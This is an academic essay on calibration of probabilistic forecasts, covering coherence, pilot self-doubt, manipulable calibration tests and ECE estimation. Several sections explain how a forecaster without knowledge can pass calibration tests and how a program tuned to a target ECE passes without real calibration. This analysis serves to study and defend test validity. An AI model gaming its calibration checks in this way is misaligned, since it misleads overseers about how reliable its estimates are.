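The obvious remedy for a bad record is recalibration, such as replacing 30% with 20% if it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast. An outsider can easily do this, but Dawid objected to forecasters doing it to themselves. Their 30% was supposed to be the probability of rain given everything they knew, including their own record. If they replace it with 20%, they have two probabilities for the same event on the same information. Dawid concluded, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent."

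A coherent forecaster can still learn. One who starts out unsure how rainy the town is will raise their forecasts after a wet month. But each forecast already includes that learning, and coherence rules out any further correction.

Dawid saw this as a fault in the theory of coherence, not a reason to leave bad forecasts alone. Many Bayesians accept what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen, because no later evidence could then raise it. Dawid allowed an exception for events that one can safely ignore, such as a dart landing on one exactly specified point. Miscalibration can't be safely ignored, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet coherence forces them to give it probability zero. This shook his confidence in the "universal applicability of the theory of coherence."

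Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a statistical program for medical diagnosis, using it as long as it seems to work and modifying or discarding it once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. He admitted that he could not give logical rules for when to do this, and that this incoherent procedure might not perform any better than a coherent one.

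In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He pointed out that coherence is a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon see something happen that they considered impossible. Kadane also observed that nobody could write down Π in full, because they would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology and decide in advance how to respond to it.

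Kadane's second point greatly weakens the charge of incoherence. If nobody has a complete Π, the probabilities that real forecasters announce are approximations, and a bad record is evidence that the approximation is poor. A forecaster can improve an approximation without holding two probabilities for one event. But then the theorem gives real forecasters no assurance, because it applies only to forecasts calculated from a complete Π.

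Even for an ideal forecaster, the assurance has no value as evidence, because the person with the theory about odd-numbered days has it too. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, called long-run calibration "otiose" because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of achieving it, so it gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

### A world in which the forecasts are always wrong

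Dawid had left open whether some ingenious distribution could take account of its own calibration record and never be miscalibrated, though he doubted it. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), settled the question in a single page. Take any forecasting rule, and imagine a world in which the true chance of rain depends on the rule's forecast x as follows:

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½

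f(x) = 1 − x if x is greater than ½

The true chance never equals the forecast. In the top line it is always higher by a half, and in the bottom line the two could be equal only at x = ½, which that line excludes. Some values are:

| Forecast | True chance of rain | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 50 too low |
| 30% | 80% | 50 too low |
| 50% | 100% | 50 too low |
| 60% | 40% | 20 too high |
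| 90% | 10% | 80 too high |

If the forecaster says 30% on a thousand days, it rains on about 800 of them. Recalibrating does not help. If the forecaster switches to 80% to match that record, it rains on 20% of days. Switching to 20% leads to rain on 70% of days, and switching to 70% leads to rain on 30%, which returns the forecaster to the original forecast of 30%.

Some outcomes react to forecasts. Drivers avoid a road after hearing a forecast of heavy traffic, and a learning agent can change what it proposes in response to a guardrail's decisions. Weather does not react, but the proof does not require it to. A fixed forecasting rule gives a definite forecast after any given past, so one can write out in advance a list of wet and dry days on which the rule will fail.

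The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) describes a simpler world of this kind, in which it snows on a day exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of snowy days so far and divides by the total number of days so far plus two. The first forecast is 1/2, so it doesn't snow. The second is 1/3, so it snows, and the third is 2/4, so it doesn't. The weather keeps alternating between dry and snowy days forever. It never snows on days with a forecast of 50% and always snows on days with a lower one. Yet nearly all the forecasts are close to 50%, and it snows on half of all days, so an analyst who put all the forecasts near 50% into one bin would find nothing wrong.

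Oakes's result and Dawid's theorem are compatible because a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it would be miscalibrated. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that this set is uncountably infinite for every forecasting rule, and concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid answered that an uncountable set can still be negligible, and that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail.

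Belot instead measures the size of a set of sequences by topology, which does not depend on anyone's probabilities. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite run of days to a sequence, and one of them, the spoiler, wants the forecaster to fail. On each turn the spoiler adds snow when the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, until the average error is at least 25 percentage points on either the low forecasts or the high ones. This always works, because each day the spoiler adds has an error of at least 50 points. The spoiler can do this on every turn, whatever the opponent does in between, so the two averages never both settle to zero. By a standard theorem, this winning strategy implies that the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds are "meagre", the topologist's term for a negligible set. In this sense, any forecasting rule fails on a typical sequence,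 and all computable rules fail on the same typical sequences.

Belot's result does not mean that a forecaster will probably fail. Consider somebody who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin. The law of large numbers gives this forecaster a 100% chance of being calibrated in the long run, but the sequences on which it happens are still meagre. In a topologically typical sequence, the running share of snowy days swings between almost 0% and almost 100% for ever, and no real weather record looks like that. What the result does undermine is Dawid's reply to Schervish, because the claim that the bad sequences are negligible turns out to depend on which notion of negligible one chooses. Belot accepts that practical statisticians have little to fear from this. His target is the view that rationality requires coherence, since on that view rationality also requires certainty of success at a task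 where, by one reasonable measure, success is rare. (A forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can win some variants of the game.)

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the weather is not an adversary and that calibration needs only a sensible prior. Dawid himself set out the argument, which assumes that a fixed process generates the data, that the forecaster considers a family of processes that includes it, and that the prior gives weight to every member. If enough data would identify the right process, the forecaster's beliefs will concentrate on it. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities, so they become calibrated in fact and not just in the forecaster's opinion.

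For example, a Bayesian arrives at Laplace's rule by assuming that each day has the same unknown chance of snow, independently of the others, and starting with equal weight on all values of that chance. If the assumption is true, the forecasts converge on the true chance. The rule fails on the alternating weather because that weather violates the assumption.

A good calibration record is weak evidence that the true process is in the family. Dawid showed that Laplace's rule will pass the ordinary check whenever the overall frequency of snow settles to some limit, which happens in many worlds where the days are not independent. Suppose that 80% of snowy days are followed by another snowy day and 80% of dry days by another dry one. It then snows on half of all days, the forecasts approach 50%, and the reliability diagram looks perfect. But it snows on 80% of the days that follow snow and 20%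 of the days that follow dry weather, so a 50% forecast is wrong by 30 points every day.

A test set of only the days after snow exposes the mistake. Dawid's theorem allows any number of such test sets, and every failure is a reason to reject the model. But passing them doesn't prove that the true process is in the family, because there are always more test sets nobody has thought of. Kadane comments that no finite run of days strictly contradicts a claim about the long run, so even rejecting a model requires judgment.

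Making the family larger raises the chance that it includes the truth, but the prior may then fail to converge on it. As Belot notes, David Freedman showed in the 1960s that when each observation has infinitely many possible values, typical priors fail to converge on the truth for typical true processes, although some carefully constructed priors always converge. A Bayesian with a very large family of theories therefore has to worry about the shape of the prior as well as whether the family includes the truth. The guarantee for the cautious Bayesian guardrail also depended on the prior probability of the true theory.

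That leaves the record of actual forecasts, which is always finite. Seidenfeld objected that a calibration score over a short period rewards dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on nine days and it rained on four of them. On the tenth day a storm is approaching, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 90%. If the forecaster reports 90%, the expected calibration error over the ten days is 0.06 if it rains and 0.14 if it doesn't, which averages 0.068 when weighted by that belief. If the forecaster says 50% again, the error is 0 if it rains, because five of the ten days were then wet, and 0.10 if it doesn't, which averages 0.01. The forecaster therefore gets a much better score by ignoring the storm and reporting the usual frequency of rain.

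The Brier score does not have this defect because it is a proper scoring rule. Seidenfeld's objection is also about forecasters who know how they will be scored and care about the result. A calibration check can still be informative if the forecaster doesn't know it is coming or has no reason to improve the result.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Dawid's puzzle resembles a question in philosophy about how people should respond to evidence that their own thinking is unreliable. The standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, and Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2014) discusses it at length. A pilot flying to Hawaii calculates from the instruments that there is enough fuel. Ground control then warns that the plane is at an altitude where pilots risk hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning, and that pilots doing this kind of calculation there are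 right only 50% of the time. How confident should the pilot now be that there is enough fuel?

Many philosophers answer 50%. Schoenfield shows that they need both the principle that confidence should equal expected reliability and the principle that people must estimate their reliability without using the reasoning in question. Without the second principle, an overconfident pilot could argue, "Half the pilots up here get it wrong, but I have worked out that there is enough fuel, so I must be in the half that gets it right."

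White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should regard their own beliefs as they regard the readings of an instrument. If a thermometer reads 53 degrees and such readings are right half the time, one should be 50% confident that the temperature is 53 degrees. It would be absurd to infer from the reading that the temperature is 53 degrees, and then conclude that the thermometer must be right this time. The overconfident pilot's argument has the same form. White finds difficulties with the comparison. For example, it seems to imply that people may not trust their own convictions over somebody else's unless they already had reason to think themselves more reliable. He suggests on probabilistic grounds that this predicament may be less bad than it seems.

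Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), gives a precise rule. Let q be the claim that there is enough fuel, P the pilot's degree of belief, and PR an objective probability, such as one estimated from a track record. Roush's rule is

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

Under this rule, if people learn that they believe q to degree n, and that q has an objective probability of z when they believe it to that degree, they should believe q to degree z. If the pilot was 99% confident, and pilots with that confidence at that altitude are right half the time, then n is 99%, z is 50%, and the pilot should lower their confidence to 50%. By the same rule, someone whose record shows underconfidence should become more confident.

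Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, a widely accepted norm that people who know the objective probability of something should believe it to that degree. The two facts in the rule together imply that the objective probability of q is z, so someone who knows both should believe q to degree z. The rule also avoids Seidenfeld's objection about hedging, because it fixes one answer for each case and offers no reward for improving an overall score.

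The pilot may also doubt the warning. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability. The calculation is 50% reliable if the warning applies, and 99% was right if it doesn't. If the pilot thinks there is an 80% chance that the warning applies, the corrected figure is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 99%, or about 60%.

Some of Roush's colleagues thought this was the incoherent self-correction that Dawid described. She thanks Seidenfeld and the philosopher Brian Skyrms for their patience "despite believing that I am incoherent". The dispute is about how well people know their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that a person with perfect knowledge of their own beliefs cannot coherently be more than 99% sure of something while also giving a chance above 5% that they are highly confident of it and wrong,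 because it would then have a chance above 5% of being false. Roush rejects the assumption of perfect self-knowledge. She argues that how strongly somebody believes something is an empirical fact about them, and that rationality no more requires certainty about it than about the number of people with swine flu. Even slight uncertainty about one's own degree of belief makes large self-doubt coherent.

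That is a fair description of people, who often can't tell whether they are 85% or 90% sure. It fits Dawid's weather forecaster less well, because the forecaster calculates and announces each number and therefore knows it exactly. Dawid and Roush would both have a forecaster with a bad record change the numbers, so their disagreement over whether this breaks the laws of probability makes little practical difference.

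### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield asks which claim the pilot should be 50% confident in. At 50% the choice makes no difference, because the opposite claim also gets 50%, so suppose instead that pilots are right 60% of the time. The pilot could give 60% to the conclusion they reached, or to the conclusion the instruments support, which is the opposite one if the pilot made a mistake.

Schoenfield argues that a rule based on the conclusion a person reached makes it too easy to be rational. Someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins in the morning, after coffee, might one morning see a coin land heads 100 times in a row and conclude that tails must be next. Under the rule, high confidence in tails would be rational, because the person's record is good and the rule ignores the quality of this particular piece of reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All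 the Evidence*, proposed a rule based instead on what the evidence supports, so that someone who reasoned badly does not get the same credit as someone who reasoned well.

That rule has its own problems. A person who has misread the evidence cannot follow it, because they do not know which conclusion the evidence supports. Schoenfield also describes a parent who is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition, and who discovers that such estimates have always been 20 points too high. The parent can infer that the evidence supports 60%, but a rule of this kind has them subtract 20 points from that, and the resulting 40% is clearly wrong. White has a more general doubt, which Schoenfield quotes: if the evidence helps to fix a person's confidence, "why shouldn't it just do the whole job?"

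Schoenfield tentatively proposes treating the rule as a guide to reasoning rather than as an account of which beliefs the evidence justifies. People would use the rule after reaching a conclusion, so it should apply to the conclusion they reached.

For somebody who wants calibrated numbers, the rule based on the actual conclusion is clearly better. If 100 pilots receive the 60% warning and each gives 60% to their own answer, about 60 of them are right, and the group is calibrated. In Elga's story the instruments logically settle the question, so the conclusion they support is always true. If all 100 pilots gave 60% to that conclusion instead, they would be right every time and underconfident by 40 points. The coin case is not a counterexample, because calibration is different from rationality, and a group of cases with a high success rate can include some terrible reasoning. *Being Rational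 and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) asks when we can infer that people are irrational from finding that, say, only 60% of the opinions they are 80% confident in are true.

### Which record to use

All these rules need a figure for reliability but don't supply one. Roush recognises that this threatens a regress like Hume's, because once the pilot's confidence has moved from 99% to 50%, we can also ask how reliable the new figure is.

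She answers that each correction needs new evidence, which quickly runs out. To check the 50%, the pilot would need records of pilots who started at 99% and then corrected themselves to 50%. Cases of people who simply felt 50% confident would not do, because they arrived at the number in a different way. Each further correction adds another condition, so fewer cases qualify, and Roush suspects that in real life there are often none left after the first correction. On her account, people who second-guess themselves endlessly mistake each new question for the previous one, and so overlook that they have no evidence about it. Millican reached much the same conclusion in his reply to Hume.

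This is a good reason to stop correcting, but it does not show that the last figure is right. Roush's rule also requires the person to choose among records at the first step. She recommends using the most specific group of cases for which they have data and whose features they have reason to think relevant. These invented records illustrate the choice.

| Past fuel calculations made with 99% confidence | Cases | Share correct | Margin of error (two standard errors) |
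|---|---|---|---|
| All altitudes | 1,000 | 95% | ±1 point |
| This altitude | 40 | 50% | ±16 points |
| This altitude, by this pilot | 10 | 70% | ±29 points |

The large group gives a precise estimate, but not of what the pilot wants to know. The smallest group fits the pilot's situation best, but its ten cases provide very little evidence. Narrowing it further, to flights on this route or after a short night, would soon leave no cases. Someone has to judge which features matter and how much precision to give up for a closer fit, and that judgment could also be badly calibrated.

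So the regress restarts, though in a milder form. One can test a policy for choosing records, such as "use the narrowest group with at least 30 cases", by applying it to hundreds of earlier flights and checking whether the resulting figures matched the outcomes. This gives evidence about the policy only for those flights as a group. The pilot still has to assume that the present flight belongs with them. Seidenfeld made a related point about surveys that measure people's calibration in order to correct it. He concluded that the results are useless without proper attention to how the questions are connected.

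The pilot therefore has several candidate figures and no record that shows which one to use. Whether that matters depends on the decision. A pilot who will continue only if at least 90% sure of the fuel should turn back whichever of the two records from this altitude they use, and needs only to be confident that altitude is relevant. If the threshold were 60%, the decision would depend on whether the pilot used the 40 cases or the ten.

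## Whether an outside test can tell knowledge from clever guessing

An outsider can test forecasters' calibration by recording their forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. This works when forecasters report what they believe, but it can fail when they are trying to pass the test. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass on every possible sequence of wet and dry days by choosing forecasts partly at random. The result took seven years to get from technical report to journal, and Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many editors rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

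### Passing without knowing anything

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. By this coarse standard, the 25% forecasts are right if it rains on at most half of the days that receive them, and the 75% forecasts are right if it rains on at least half of theirs. The forecaster keeps two running totals. The excess is the number of wet days beyond half among the 25% days, and the shortfall is the number of wet days missing from half among the 75% days. If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75%. If there is a shortfall but no excess, the forecaster says 25%. If both totals are positive, the forecaster draws at random and says 25% with probability

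shortfall / (shortfall + excess)

For example, suppose that after 100 days it has rained on 26 of the 40 days with a 25% forecast, 6 more than half, and on 27 of the 60 days with a 75% forecast, 3 fewer than half. The forecaster then says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3.

| Next day's weather | If the draw gives 25% | If the draw gives 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | excess rises to 6.5 | shortfall falls to 2.5 |
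| Dry | excess falls to 5.5 | shortfall rises to 3.5 |

The squares of the two totals now add up to 45. Whether or not it rains, their expected sum after the next day is 45.25. The weights in the draw balance the possible gains and losses, so the sum grows by at most a quarter per day on average. After 10,000 days its expected value is at most 2,500, so neither total is typically above 50 days, or 0.5% of the record. The same method works with a finer set of forecasts.

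This is compatible with Oakes's proof that every fixed forecasting rule fails in some world. An opponent who knows a fixed rule and the past can work out the next forecast and choose weather that contradicts it. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up for a forecaster who randomises, in which the opponent sees everything except the random draw. If the weather could react to the number drawn, it could rain after every 25% and stay dry after every 75%, and both totals would grow for ever. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover outcomes that respond to the announced forecast, as traffic does.

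### The minimax proof

In 1995, Hart found a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may give only probabilities that are multiples of 10%.

A forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance, can work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% then means that the true probability was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, chance moves the observed frequency by at most another five points or so, which puts it between 60% and 80%. So whatever strategy the rainmaker uses, a forecaster who knows it can keep the calibration error within about 10 points.

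Real forecasters do not know the rainmaker's strategy, so they need one strategy that works against every strategy the rainmaker might use. In general, having a separate reply to each strategy does not imply that a single reply works against all of them. Hart points out that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the inference is valid for games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise among them. A single randomised strategy therefore keeps the expected error small whatever the rainmaker does.

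In Hart's version, reducing the expected error to at most 1/N takes no more than N³ days, which is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for one point. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but, unlike the procedure with two forecasts, does not construct one.

### Harder tests have the same weakness

A tester can also check calibration on selected days, as with Dawid's test sets, and so catch some forecasters who look calibrated over all days combined. However, Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) reports that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single randomised procedure can pass every check on any countable list, even the list of all checks that a computer could carry out. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) notes that no computer could run the forecaster's procedure for that last list.

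Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to tests in general. The version in Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) has three conditions:

- Each day the forecaster announces probabilities for that day's outcome only, and the verdict depends only on these announcements and the outcomes.
- Whatever process generates the outcomes, an expert who announces its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
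- The test is a Borel function, a mathematical condition that any test a person could actually run would meet.

Then for every δ > 0 there is a randomized way of choosing forecasts that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes. If true experts pass 95% of the time, someone who knows the test but not what generates the outcomes can pass almost 95% of the time too, which makes the test manipulable.

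Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, reached the same conclusion for forecasters who submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every day after every possible past. Their result requires that any rejection come after finitely many days and not depend on the theory's predictions for later days. The test must therefore give the same verdict to two theories that have made the same predictions so far.

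The proofs extend the minimax argument. A lottery over weather processes is itself a weather process, so a forecaster who knew the rainmaker's lottery could announce its probabilities and pass as a true expert. The second condition guarantees this, so non-experts can also pass any test that is never unfair to experts.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows how easily a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test. The tester takes a benchmark, such as a fair coin, and passes forecasters who gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten days of rain or no rain can produce 1,024 sequences, and the coin gives each a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, and because it was picked at random, the chance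 of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever the weather.

Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows which tests the tester might use and how likely each one is. A random mixture of tests that are fair to experts is itself fair to experts, so the theorem applies to the mixture. Proper scoring rules do not solve the problem either, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is. A tester who doesn't know that cannot tell whether a Brier score of 0.20 is excellent or poor. Foster and Vohra conclude in their survey that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

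### Tests that work, and their price

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test can resist manipulation if the forecaster has to submit a complete theory and the verdict may depend on what the theory predicts for the distant future. Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Pomatto explains the idea with swans. Under any theory, the probability that the first n swans are white and a black one appears later shrinks to zero as n grows. The tester finds an n for which this probability is below 5% under the submitted theory, and rejects the theory if the first n swans are white and a later one is black. For a theory on which each swan is white with probability 99%, independently of the others, n is 299. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can choose among theories at random, but if a long enough run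 of white swans is followed by a black one, the test rejects practically all of them.

The drawback is that the tester may wait forever for a result. After 299 white swans, the theory can still fail but can never pass, because a later swan might be black. Few human forecasters could submit a complete theory, a point Kadane made about Dawid's coherent forecaster. A computer program comes closer, because a tester with access to it can run it on invented pasts.

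The tester can instead assume something about the process, for example that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, and require forecasters to name that chance in advance. Choosing one of these processes at random produces a process outside the class, because a wet week then makes rain on later days more likely. The minimax argument therefore no longer works. Pomatto proves that a class of processes allows a good test exactly when some average over the class is far enough from every member of it. The best test then compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who initially knows only the class.

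In this example the Bayesian could use Laplace's rule. Over 100 days, a forecaster who names 70% beats it only if between 61 and 79 days are wet. That happens about 96% of the time if the true chance is 70%, and almost never if it is 30%. The trick of excluding one sequence no longer works, because such a theory is outside the class. But if the assumption about the weather is wrong, the tester may reject a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni observe that the assumption can also make the expert unnecessary, because a tester who knew this much could learn the chance of rain from the data alone. Weaker assumptions sometimes suffice. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test of day-by-day forecasts for processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information.

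Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, proposes a test in which the tester starts with a prior over all the processes they consider possible. To pass, the expert must assign the data a higher probability than the tester's own forecasts do, and must keep disagreeing with those forecasts. An ignorant forecaster has zero probability of passing under the tester's prior. A true expert fails if the tester quickly learns the right probabilities alone, but then the tester has little need for an expert. This seems an acceptable limitation, though the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the prior is.

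Limits on computing power can also make a test hard to game. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which some sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails by giving such a sequence a low probability when it occurs, so passing without knowledge would require factoring large numbers, which most experts think an ordinary computer cannot do efficiently. These limits don't protect the ordinary calibration test, as the procedure with two forecasts shows. In their survey, Foster and Vohra advise testers to be wary when a forecaster vastly more complicated than the test passes it.

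The last approach is to test several forecasters against each other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed cross-calibration, which checks outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. In the months when one economist gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%, the observed frequency of rises cannot match both forecasts. If this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one of the economists must fail the test.

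A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. An ignorant rival fails with probability 1, except on a "meagre" set of processes. "Meagre" means small in the topological sense that Belot used, which does not imply that the exceptions are improbable. The forecasters must announce their numbers simultaneously, or the ignorant one could copy the informed one.

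Comparing forecasters is harder when none of them knows the truth. A stricter version of the test still prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on a small set of sequences, but it fails some true experts. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if a comparative test always selects a forecaster who knows the truth when there is one, then several ignorant forecasters can pass it independently. Cross-calibration also needs disagreement, because two forecasters who share the same mistaken beliefs will give similar numbers and get similar results.

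### Calibration without losing knowledge

Experts can also use the Foster–Vohra method to guarantee calibration, but they would then ignore what they know about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration and keep that knowledge. They call doing both "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old ones' Brier score by the old calibration score.

Ordinary recalibration does this in hindsight, because it corrects the probability given to each group of days and leaves the grouping unchanged. Foster and Hart showed that a simple rule achieves nearly the same result day by day. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. For the forecaster who said 75% on odd days, which were always wet, and 25% on even days, which were always dry, the rule gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days from the third day on.

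For m different forecasts and t days, they proved that

new Brier score ≤ old Brier score − old calibration score + m(ln t + 1)/t

This holds for any weather and any original forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. The last term comes from having to learn the frequencies. With 11 possible forecasts, it is at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The method needs many repetitions of each forecast. Like any recalibration, it only relabels groups of days, so it cannot improve on forecasts that are already calibrated.

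The corrected forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated, and correcting them again raises the same problem. Foster and Hart end this regress with a randomised procedure that is calibrated and also calibeats the expert's original forecasts. The procedure keeps a separate record for each combination of the expert's forecast and its own.

All this concerns the Brier score, but people who act on forecasts care about other losses. Any decision problem creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from taking the action that looked best under the forecast. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, which they revised in June 2026, asked which guarantees survive under every bounded proper scoring rule. Calibration does. If K is the Brier calibration score and M limits how much a rule's penalties can vary, then

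calibration score under the other rule ≤ M√K

In a decision problem, the left-hand side is the decision-maker's regret, which is the average extra loss from acting on the stated probabilities instead of the observed frequencies in each group. So if the forecasts' calibration error shrinks to zero in the long run, regret does too for any decision with bounded losses. But the bound is loose when the worst outcome is catastrophic, because M is then very large.

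Calibeating does not carry over in the same way. Foster and Hart give two perfectly calibrated forecasters for ten days, five of them wet. The first gives a 20% chance of rain on five days and 80% on the other five. The second gives 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. The spherical score, another proper rule, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a penalty.

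| Forecaster | Brier score | Spherical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.160 | 0.1754 |
| 50%, 100% and 0% | 0.150 | 0.1757 |

The second forecaster does better on the Brier score and slightly worse on the other. Which of two calibrated forecasters knows more can therefore depend on how the forecasts will be used.

The procedure that records combinations of forecasts can calibeat under all bounded proper scoring rules at once. Using past frequencies does so only when penalties change gradually with the forecast, and it fails for some scoring rules with sudden jumps. A guardrail that permits every action whose estimate is below a fixed threshold creates such a jump, so correcting its estimates with past frequencies carries no general guarantee of better decisions.

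### What a pass is worth

If a forecaster knows the test, learns each outcome before the next forecast and wants to pass, passing is almost no evidence of what the forecaster knows. It does show that the stated probabilities matched the frequencies during the test, which has some value for anyone who acted on them. But an ignorant forecaster achieves the match by compensating for earlier errors in later forecasts. In the example with two forecasts, the 75% on day 101 reflects the accumulated errors, not that day's weather. Compensating later doesn't help when the first serious error has irreversible consequences, and the forecaster stops compensating when they no longer receive outcomes or no longer need to pass.

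Passing a test is stronger evidence of knowledge when the forecaster is not trying to pass. The theorems show that there is a strategy for passing without knowledge, but nobody follows such a strategy by accident. Olszewski and Sandroni call testing "unproblematic" when forecasters report honestly. A pass is then ordinary statistical evidence, and it is strong if a miscalibrated forecaster would rarely pass. Failing counts against forecasters whether or not they were trying to pass, because a true expert seldom fails.

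A computer program can count as trying to pass without having intentions, depending on how its developers built it. If they adjusted it until its ECE fell below a target, they selected it for passing, and a low ECE on that test is weak evidence of anything else. Training on the Brier score, by contrast, rewards a program for telling cases apart as well as for calibration. A program that answers a thousand yes-or-no questions in one batch gets no feedback, so it cannot run the Foster–Vohra procedure. If it knows the overall share of yes answers, however, it can still pass by stating that share every time.

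## Measuring calibration error from a finite sample

Even if a program doesn't adjust its estimates to pass a test, an analyst still has to work out its calibration error from a limited number of outcomes. The usual method, binned expected calibration error (ECE), can give a result that is too high or too low.

### Noise and cancellation

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 forecasts, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst sorts them into ten bins of 100. The true calibration error is zero, but the observed frequency in each bin still varies by chance. In a bin whose forecasts are close to p, the standard deviation of that frequency is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is five percentage points in the middle of the range and about two at the ends. ECE averages the absolute gaps between forecast and observed frequency, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The average absolute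 gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives an ECE of about 0.03 across the ten bins. With 10 forecasts per bin it would be about 0.10, and with 10,000 per bin about 0.003.

Noise inflates the estimated ECE much less for a badly calibrated model than for a well-calibrated one. If the true gap in every bin is 0.10, chance makes some measured gaps larger and others smaller, and the estimate stays close to 0.10. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner showed that an approximation to the ECE estimate falls as the test set grows, and falls fastest for well-calibrated models. This distorts comparisons, because with 100 forecasts per bin, a correction that reduces the true error from 0.10 to zero will appear to reduce it only to 0.03.

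Averaging within a bin can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a bin covers 0.6 to 0.8, and half its forecasts are 0.65 and half are 0.75. The event happens 75% of the time when the forecast is 0.65 and 65% of the time when it is 0.75. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the bin shows no error even though every forecast in it is off by 0.10, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

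Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never overstates calibration error if the sample is unlimited, but can hide nearly all of it. For any set of bins and any model whose outputs vary continuously over the whole range, they construct a data distribution in which the binned error is zero and the true error, measured as a root mean square, is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures. The estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer bins.

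Narrower bins therefore reduce cancellation, but each holds fewer forecasts, so the noise grows. Splitting the 1,000 forecasts into 100 bins would raise the calibrated model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.10. The best number of bins varies by model because it depends on how quickly the true frequency changes with the stated probability, which the analyst is trying to find out.

### Removing the noise

The noise can be estimated and subtracted. Meteorologists devised the correction, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how much data it saves. For each stated probability s, let n be the number of forecasts and y the observed frequency. The corrected squared gap is

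(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(n − 1)

The second term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. If an event forecast at 80% happens on 76 of 100 occasions, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0018. The difference is slightly below zero, so the four-point shortfall is no evidence of miscalibration. If the event happens on only 65 occasions, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0023. The difference is 0.0202, the square of 0.14, so the correction reduces the estimated gap only from 15 points to about 14.

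Negative results have to stay in the average because they offset the positive ones that chance produces elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a model that uses B different probabilities about equally often, the uncorrected method needs data in proportion to B and the corrected one in proportion to √B. Going from 10 to 1,000 possible outputs thus multiplies the data needed by about 100 for the uncorrected method and about 10 for the corrected one.

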